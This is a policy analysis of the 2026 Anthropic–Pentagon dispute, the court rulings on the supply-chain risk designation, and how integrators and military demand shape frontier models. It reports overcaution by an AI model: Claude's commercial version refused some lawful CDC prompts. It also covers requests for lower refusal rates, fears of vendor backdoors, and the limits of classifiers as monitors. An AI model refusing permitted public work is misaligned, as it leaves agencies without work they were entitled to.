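Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, as Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial policy, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations.

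In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare" (roughly, weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision). Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording for three months.

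According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about who had the right to decide on such uses, not about anything the Pentagon planned to do.

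Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

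Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The timing suggests that at least one senior official thought a deal was still possible despite the designation. That week, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

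Other developers could learn from the exclusion which contract terms the Pentagon would not tolerate, but almost nothing about which model capabilities it wanted. Apart from the dispute over restrictions, Anthropic's government customers had given the company only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

### The arguments over who decides

The Pentagon's case is partly about democracy. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* objects to Anthropic mainly because Amodei was not elected, unlike the Congress that writes the laws and the president who commands the armed forces.

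There is also a practical argument against letting the vendor of a critical system keep control over lawful military uses. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" this creates. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government. Michael gave an example, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, described this as an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operations. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a commander in the middle of an attack would still have good reason not to want to make that call.

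Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it. The episode is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation, though it understandably alarmed officials who already distrusted the company.

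Anthropic defended its two restrictions on different grounds. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. For example, agencies can lawfully buy some commercial data on where Americans go, and a model could combine millions of these records into individual profiles far faster than human analysts could.

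The reliability argument is a good reason for a supplier to speak up, since the developer has watched its model fail in training and testing. But models are improving quickly, so the argument may not stay true for long. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before using it, so it could check the claim itself. The surveillance argument gets stronger as models improve, but closing gaps in the law is normally a job for Congress. Anthropic could reply that until Congress acts, it would be the one supplying the surveillance tool.

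Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendors. The lawsuits were therefore about what else the Pentagon could do to a company that refused its terms.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws. Congress allows challenges under the second only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

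| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
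| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful under the Constitution, and any other error was harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Michael had written that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with backdoors. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's systems, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted, which rested largely on the company's public criticism. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against protected speech. She pointed out that officials had also threatened to declare the company essential, had kept negotiating after the designation and were still discussing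 joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong hacking capabilities.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, MeriTalk reported, weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, and this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

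Much of the ruling depends on the meanings of two verbs. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. In this sense, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version to decline certain requests. The majority did not think it mattered that Anthropic has no remote switch, because the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how each one behaves.

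The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Lin described one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that refusals can interfere with public work, but it is weak evidence about the version the Pentagon was using.

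Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" must refer to deliberate subversion through deception, because in the statute it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

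The words "any person" in the 2018 law give the majority's reading some support, but the Pentagon could apply the same reasoning to any frontier developer, since all of them train their models to decline some requests. This makes a developer's training choices a possible ground for exclusion, so it matters more than the dispute over contract terms for how procurement shapes AI capabilities.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November,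 with no settlement announced (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

Until the court changes the ruling, the designation bars Claude from Pentagon work on covered systems. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explains that the designation doesn't stop a defense contractor from using Claude for other customers.

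### What OpenAI and other rivals accepted

OpenAI extended its agreement to classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It accepted use for all lawful purposes. Its stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons sound much like Anthropic's, but the contract defines them differently. OpenAI's published wording on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it mostly commits the Pentagon to rules it already has. Anthropic wanted a limit that would apply even where the law allowed the use.

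The companies also enforce their limits differently. Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual. The company could not see the prompts, and the monitoring program that came with Claude Gov could not block requests or send its risk scores back to Anthropic. OpenAI gave the Pentagon broader legal permission than Anthropic would, but if it runs its own classifiers, as it says, it kept more technical control.

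Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's arrangement was "safety theater". He wrote this hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic and turned to OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral, but classifiers do have real limits. A classifier may detect that someone is compiling files on thousands of people, but it usually can't determine whether a court has approved the search, or whether a list of coordinates will go to an analyst or to a weapon. For that, OpenAI would have to rely on its cleared staff or on what the Pentagon tells it.

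The D.C. Circuit's reasoning might also apply more strongly to OpenAI's safeguards than it did to Anthropic's contract, because a classifier that blocks a lawful request plainly denies the product's function. OpenAI is safe from exclusion mainly because the Pentagon has agreed to its arrangement, and officials could change their minds.

Hegseth's order covers every AI contract, so the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks probably all accepted some form of "any lawful use". Without the full agreements, the public can't tell which of them negotiated technical safeguards like OpenAI's.

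### NSPM-11

In June 2026, President Trump addressed the same problem in NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It includes requirements on assurance, as well as clauses on ending agreements with suppliers and on vendors disabling systems already in the field.

Ending an agreement is a much milder penalty than the one Anthropic received. A developer that loses its agreement loses a customer, but other contractors can keep using its models. Government contracts bring frontier developers so little revenue that the threat of termination alone is unlikely to influence them much.

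The issue of disabling fielded systems goes back to Michael's fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a war. A developer that hands over a model for the government to run gives up little by agreeing not to disable it, since it can't reach the model afterward. The issue matters more for a developer that runs part of the system itself. If OpenAI's classifiers started blocking requests during an operation, the Pentagon might well consider the system disabled. A strict rule against disabling systems could therefore push developers to hand over control of their safeguards, or to train the behavior they want into the model before delivery. That training would affect the model more than any change to a usage policy.

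### What other developers learned

The safest course for a supplier is to avoid limits that the government might one day dislike. Trade groups made this point in court. ACT (2026), which represents small technology firms, told the D.C. Circuit that the exclusion could discourage such firms from bringing new technology to the government. These groups are advocates, but their members have a lot at stake. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome have since advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, although the ruling doesn't require them to.

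Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, although their companies stood to gain its government business. Their managers may have disagreed, but a company that accepts terms its researchers oppose risks losing some of those researchers.

Developers could also conclude from Mythos that a company with a capability the government badly wants seems able to keep some of its limits and still find willing agencies. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, which Anthropic had offered for defensive security work. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together. This pattern rewards skill at hacking and repairing software more than obedience, although Anthropic would have had commercial reasons to build Mythos anyway.

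### Changed terms or changed training?

There is good evidence that the Pentagon changed the terms on which developers sell their models, but very little that it changed how they train them. The closest evidence is a request for "minimal refusal rates" in a draft OpenAI agreement, wording that OpenAI says it rejected. The Pentagon and OpenAI signed the related document four weeks after Hegseth's order, so the request may have been part of the same effort.

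In September, Vincent reported that the Pentagon had begun deploying "military-tuned" frontier models as it moved classified work off Claude. The phrase is as vague as xAI's "government-optimized" and doesn't show that anyone retrained a model. Anthropic probably did train Claude Gov to refuse less, but the Pentagon was using it by March 2025, months before anyone there asked for "any lawful use" or threatened to exclude Anthropic.

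The strongest incentive to change training came only in September, when the D.C. Circuit treated a developer's influence over each new version of a model as part of the risk. Models trained since then may not have reached the Pentagon yet. Comparing how often government and commercial versions refuse the same lawful military requests, before and after January 2026, would help show whether the Pentagon's demands had an effect, but only the developers and the government have the access to do this.

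The exclusion has changed which companies' models the armed forces use. As in the Cold War, the government may have more influence by choosing among suppliers than by redirecting any one of them. The developers that accepted its terms now receive the feedback from classified work, and perhaps the test data, that Anthropic used to get. The exclusion began as a dispute about permitted uses, but it could eventually affect what these developers' models can do if that information helps them improve at military tasks.

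## Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI and where military adaptation takes place

Many military users reach a frontier model through software that another company, known as a defense integrator, built around it. Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI are among the best-known integrators. If their software can supply whatever the model lacks, the Pentagon's requests may never reach the people who train models, and buying more military AI will do little to change the models they build.

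### The layers of a military AI system

If an officer asks a planning system which bridges on a route can carry a 60-ton tank, the answer depends on five layers of technology, often from different suppliers.

| Layer | What it adds to the answer | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| General model | Interprets the question and writes the reply | OpenAI, Google, xAI, Nvidia or Meta |
| Further training | Familiarity with military abbreviations and report formats | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
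| Retrieval | Finds the latest bridge surveys and puts them in front of the model | An integrator, using government data |
| Connected tools | Calculate loads and plot other routes | Integrators, weapons makers or the Pentagon |
| User software | Shows the map, checks the officer's clearance and records the request | An integrator |

Only the first two layers involve the model's weights. An integrator that needs a model to answer questions about bridges will usually choose retrieval, because the integrator can then replace a survey the day a bridge collapses and hide a secret survey from an officer without the right clearance. A model trained on the surveys would go out of date and could leak their contents.

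The Pentagon has also had trouble using classified data for training. According to The Decoder, models on Pentagon networks could process classified data but not be trained on it, and in 2026 the department was planning secure sites where developers could do that training. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that this would produce separate military versions of the models. In September, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department still could not use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data. The department was asking Congress to fund government-owned data centers under a program called AI Arsenal, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Until secure facilities were available, most adaptation to classified material probably had to happen in the layers above the model.

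### Palantir

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, phone locations, radar and other data so that commanders can follow a battle and choose targets. Project Maven began years before ChatGPT, so language models were added to the system later. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in June 2026 that Maven takes language models and "makes them actually lethal and useful on the battlefield", according to the interview page *Alex Karp* (2026). Karp was promoting his product, but his remark fairly summarizes what an integrator sells.

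In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026), people at Palantir say that language models usually make up 10 to 20 percent of a customized application, often to make it easier to use or to search messy data. It isn't clear whether this rough figure is a share of the code, the cost or the functions. Palantir also benefits if customers think most of the value lies in its own software.

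The Pentagon has expanded Maven. In May 2024 it signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. The contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub put planned spending at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Mazol said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, as the war with Iran increased demand. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

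In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Palantir's Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of the fiscal year. That status gives a program its own long-term funding in the defense budget, so Palantir no longer has to depend on money that commanders might need for fuel or training. The Army's 2025 enterprise agreement with Palantir, which has a $10 billion ceiling, also gives the company a long-term customer. Neither arrangement commits the Pentagon to the developer whose model runs inside the software. The Pentagon's most dependable demand for AI therefore goes to the integrator, and developers compete to supply the models it uses.

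### Anduril

Anduril makes drones, sensors and interceptors, and its Lattice software connects them. Lattice combines readings from radars and cameras into one picture and lets a single operator direct many machines. In January 2022, US Special Operations Command chose Anduril to integrate its defenses against drones, under a contract worth up to $968 million over ten years.

In December 2024, Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership on countering drones. They planned to train models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats, so the adaptation was meant to happen in the model itself. They said they aimed to combine urgent information faster and reduce the burden on operators. A large language model is probably too slow for tracking and aiming, because a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 140 meters in the five seconds a model might take to write a short answer. OpenAI's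 model could more easily explain to an operator what the sensors had found. There is little public information about what came of the plan or whether any of the training carried over to OpenAI's other models.

The Pentagon committed $21 billion to Palantir and Anduril systems in one month in early 2026, according to Live in the Future's *The Pentagon Gave Two Companies $21 Billion in AI Contracts*. Most of that must be contract ceilings, since the two companies together had only about $1.8 billion in defense revenue in fiscal year 2025.

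### Scale AI

Scale AI began as a data company, paying people to label images and later to write and rate answers for language models. Its customers have included AI developers and the Pentagon.

In November 2024, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy. Scale could fine-tune the model itself because Meta publishes Llama's weights. Meta had to permit military use in its license but did not have to train anything. The Intercept later reported that an advertisement showed Defense Llama recommending bombs for an attack on a building, and that weapons experts considered the advice worthless. One advertisement is a poor test of a product, but this one suggests that further training on doctrine can teach a model a field's vocabulary without much of its expertise.

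Several companies contribute to Thunderforge, a planning system that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit ordered from Scale in March 2025. Scale leads the work and supplies AI agents, Microsoft supplies language models, and Anduril contributes Lattice. The first users were to be the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale did not publish the contract's value. *Integrated AI* describes a demonstration of similar software, Scale's earlier product Donovan, which proposed three courses of action for jamming an adversary's radar, one of them involving a patrol aircraft. To do that well, a system needs current information about which aircraft are available, and a general model will not have it.

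In February 2024, the CDAO hired Scale for a year to develop ways to evaluate language models for military use. The plan included "holdout" datasets of questions and answers, which Pentagon staff would write and keep out of training so that a model could not have memorized them.

### What happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude

The exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 was close to a natural experiment. The Pentagon had to remove Claude from Maven and other systems while keeping much of the surrounding software, data and users. If most of the military specialization was in Claude, removing it should have done serious, lasting damage to those systems.

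Early reports suggested it might. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters on March 4 that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Pentagon workers considered Claude better than the alternatives and that one thought replacing it could take months. But a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing a new model was simple. Rewiring everything around it would probably be harder, according to the article.

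By September 10, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. He told Vincent and other reporters that Maven had moved "months ago". The Pentagon finished the move by early October, more than a month after its target. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

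Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's AI had no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that the Pentagon was by then using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Application developers choose which model to use.

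Some of the seven months probably went to security approvals. Palantir had long designed its software to switch between models, according to TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar on enterprise AI* (2025). But until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, so there was no known alternative to switch to. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that the department announced deals to admit systems from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX only on May 1. In June it was still testing possible replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The engineering may therefore have taken much less than seven months.

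This is good evidence that frontier models are fairly interchangeable in military software, and that much of the specialization is in the layers built on top of them. Claude was a demanding test of this because Anthropic had customized models for national security customers. If that training had given Claude an ability that no competitor could match, Maven's users would presumably have noticed its loss.

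### Reasons to doubt the official account

Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a strong incentive to say that life without Claude had "been great". Sankar says customers' ability to switch models is driving Palantir's commercial growth, so an easy replacement helped promote the company. Neither gave test results, error rates or the cost of rebuilding the workflows.

Michael also said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was comparing new OpenAI models with a Claude model the Pentagon had been phasing out since March. AI improved a great deal in those months, so users might have liked a newer Claude just as much. His comments suggest that the models still differ in ways that matter to users, even though they can do most of the same work.

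Some problems would not have shown up by September. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people learn where a model tends to fail. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Kahn also said that Claude was more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and had no connection to weapons. Replacing it may have been easy partly because its role was limited. A model that runs long operations through dozens of tools could be much harder to replace.

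The most serious difficulty is that the replacements, which Vincent called "military-tuned", may not have been ordinary commercial models. If OpenAI and xAI retrained their models to match Claude, an easy replacement would mean that military demand had influenced three developers, rather than none, as it appears to show. Nobody has published a comparison of the tuned and ordinary commercial versions on the same Maven tasks, which would help settle the question. If the ordinary versions did as well, the further training added little.

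### How military needs reach developers

Integrators can also carry military requests back to developers. Palantir held regular check-ins with Anthropic, and Albergotti reports that one of these meetings started the dispute over the capture of Venezuela's president. Anthropic denied raising the operation but said it had "routine discussions on strictly technical matters" with partners. Palantir might use such discussions to mention, for example, that Claude kept misreading a certain kind of intelligence report.

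The order of events fits this explanation. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’* (Mathews, 2026) reports that Anthropic began selling to the Pentagon through Palantir in 2024 and started working directly with the department the next year on a version of its technology for defense. But Anthropic could have learned the same things from its other government customers, so the timing doesn't show that Palantir was the source.

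Joint engineering is a more direct route. Anduril has records of real drone encounters that OpenAI could not easily collect itself, and offering them for training helps OpenAI more than a list of requirements would. A developer might accept such data even if the contract were too small to justify collecting it.

Shared tests could have the widest influence. Palantir can run several models on the same task and tell a developer where its model did worse than a competitor's. This information is more valuable to the developer because users can easily switch models. Scale was in an even better position because it wrote tests for the Pentagon while producing training data for frontier developers. Training a model on the holdout questions would have been improper, but Scale's staff could learn which skills the Pentagon cared about. Scale's influence on developers may have declined after June 2025,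 when Meta bought 49 percent of the company and some of Meta's competitors pulled back from it.

Integrators also have a reason not to tell model developers everything they learn. Palantir doesn't train frontier models, but it increasingly competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which governments and businesses use AI, as Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) points out. If a general model could plan an operation by itself, the Pentagon would need less of Palantir's software. Palantir therefore gains more from telling developers about problems it can't fix itself than from helping them train models to do the work it charges for.

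### Which requests stop at the integrator

An integrator can meet a military request without passing it on to the model's developer when the request needs only more information, another tool or a better interface. Such requests include those for current intelligence, maps, access controls, records of who asked what, and connections to other military systems. They also include many that seem to require military skill from the model. For example, a team competing in a Pentagon drone-swarm contest plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into instructions for machines. The model only has to translate English into a set format, an ability commercial customers also need, and other software flies the drones.

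Integrators pass requests on to the developer when the model itself is the obstacle. Retrieval cannot make a model fluent in a dialect it barely knows, and standing instructions can only partly help if a model keeps refusing lawful work. Faster answers and fewer mistakes over long tasks also depend heavily on the developer, but businesses want those too, so a military request for them changes little. Only a few requests both need a different model and have little commercial value, such as lower refusal rates for military subjects or familiarity with intelligence material. These are the most likely to steer a developer, and few of them are clearly about safety.

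The division of work between integrators and model developers can change. An integrator can further train an open-weight model itself, as Scale did with Llama, so wider use of models like Nemotron would mean fewer military requests for closed developers. If Congress pays for secure data centers, developers will be able to train on classified material for the first time and will receive more requests. Even then, the Pentagon would mainly influence separate military versions of their models.

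## Demand for intelligence, offensive cyber and autonomous weapons

Businesses also want most of what armed forces and intelligence agencies want from AI. Intelligence agencies collect far more messages, documents and images than their analysts can examine, and they want models to translate, summarize and connect them. A law firm going through a million emails for a lawsuit needs almost the same ability, and so does a bank tracing money through shell companies. Armed forces and software companies both want models that write code and work for hours without help. Government adds a little revenue in these areas, but the demand would exist without it. The needs unique to government here are fairly minor, such as familiarity with dialects that few people write online or with the formats of classified reports.

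In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic's terms of service ruled out uses the Pentagon wanted to move into: "battlefield management, directing interceptions, developing weapons systems". He seems to have meant the company's older terms, since Anthropic had by then offered to drop all but two of its restrictions. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Michael also wanted machines that hunt for mines by themselves in the Strait of Hormuz, and space-based interceptors that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch.

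Lawful businesses don't need interceptors, programs that pick bombing targets, or the ability to enter a foreign network secretly and stay there. Governments are the only lawful source of demand for these capabilities, so military buying could have its largest effect on them.

### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, which introduced the "any lawful use" requirement, also named seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The Department of War (2026) gave each project a single leader, monthly progress reviews and six months to produce a first demonstration.

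| Project | What the Pentagon wants | Who else wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI, which elite units and technology companies test together | Only other armed forces |
| Agent Network | AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" | Businesses want agents that plan, but not agents that help carry out attacks |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI | Makers of robots and self-driving cars want simulations, but not of combat |
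| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Many manufacturers want faster design, but few make weapons |
| Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" | Too vague to tell |
| GenAI.mil | Leading commercial models for 3 million staff | Nearly every large employer |
| Enterprise Agents | Agents for administrative work | Nearly every large employer |

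(A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

Only the last two projects have full commercial counterparts. But Agent Network and Open Arsenal depend heavily on general skills that developers are already improving for other customers, such as planning, using software tools and solving engineering problems. A company could supply much of what these projects need without training a model on military data.

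Another part of the strategy makes the projects less likely to produce specialized models. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to get the latest models to the Pentagon within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Unless a developer starts before the release, it has little time to retrain a model for military use, test it and get it approved for secure networks. The easiest way to meet the deadline is to deliver the commercial model. Hegseth also told program managers to design systems so that other companies can replace a component without the main contractor's help, which makes investing in a military version riskier for a developer.

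The strategy sends a discouraging signal about safety. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend, but he may only have meant agreement among Pentagon offices, since the passage is about speed in general. Either way, a developer would reasonably conclude that the Pentagon will reward early delivery more than an extra month of testing.

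### A $54.6 billion request

The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2025. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, a senator said the group would lead on larger one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target, while a separate program called Drone Dominance focused on small ones. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), the group's director described its purpose as proving out "a new way of warfare".

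The group received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it in 2027, about 240 times as much, according to budget documents reviewed by DefenseScoop (2026). The request exceeds OpenAI's annualized revenue. A budget of this size could make the Pentagon an important customer for frontier developers. If the group spent 5 percent of it on AI models, their developers would receive $2.7 billion a year.

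Congress has shown little sign of providing the money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon wanted $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills with a simple majority. The $350 billion included the group's $54.6 billion. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) reports that by August, three of the four congressional committees that write defense bills had released their versions, and none included the reconciliation money. Republicans were working on a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used against Iran.

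Both appropriations committees moved some money for the group into the regular budget. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* lists $1 billion, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said on November 23 that Congress was out of time for reconciliation (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). If the final amount is between $1 billion and $3 billion, the group will have about 4 to 13 times its 2026 budget, but less than 6 percent of what the Pentagon requested. At the same 5 percent share, AI developers would get $50 million to $150 million.

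The way the Pentagon asked for the money also weakened the demand signal. The Senate committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time funding undercuts the stable signals companies need before they invest. Almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from that law. The committee has an interest in this argument because annual budgets give it more control, but a company that started hiring in April because it expected the $54.6 billion would now have reason to regret it.

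### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth wants a permanent organization to buy and use these weapons. On September 30, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers the Army and Navy have to buy their own equipment. He said it would "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each armed service is also to set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

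The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and a team called Project Agincourt has until October 1, 2027, to get it running. The team's leaders set a January 7 deadline for sending President Trump a candidate for commander, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must approve a new combatant command, though the leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money was also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill.

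Congress seems more willing to create the command than to pay for it on the scale Hegseth wants. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense policy bill would permit a similar command with special powers over testing and limited powers to buy (DefenseScoop, *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*, 2026). The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, but includes rules on human judgment (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

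The command's testing powers could matter more to developers than its budget. Its field tests would give companies a target like DARPA's speech tests of the 1980s, except that the command could immediately order more of the drones that performed best.

Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which will identify the technologies the armed forces need to master, and some suppliers will help lead it. Two of its three co-directors are Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI, and Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril. Their knowledge of what is technically possible is a good reason to consult them, but the project may recommend some technologies that their companies already planned to make.

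### Who builds the autonomy

Most demand for autonomous weapons goes to companies that don't train frontier models. After the second Drone Dominance contest in September, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). In June, the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Six other companies are competing to write the autonomy software (Novelly 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*).

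There are technical reasons for giving work on autonomous weapons to specialists. Large language models are slow and usually run in distant data centers, but a small drone often has to work while the enemy is jamming its radio link. The drone needs a small, fast program that runs on board. Using specialists means that buying these weapons has little effect on how models like Claude or ChatGPT are trained, though it does not make the weapons safer.

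In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize competition for software that lets a person direct a swarm of drones by voice, and it drew frontier AI developers. Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and xAI entered together, that OpenAI's technology was part of another company's entry, and that Anthropic submitted a proposal but was not selected. Anthropic's proposal reportedly left targeting decisions to people.

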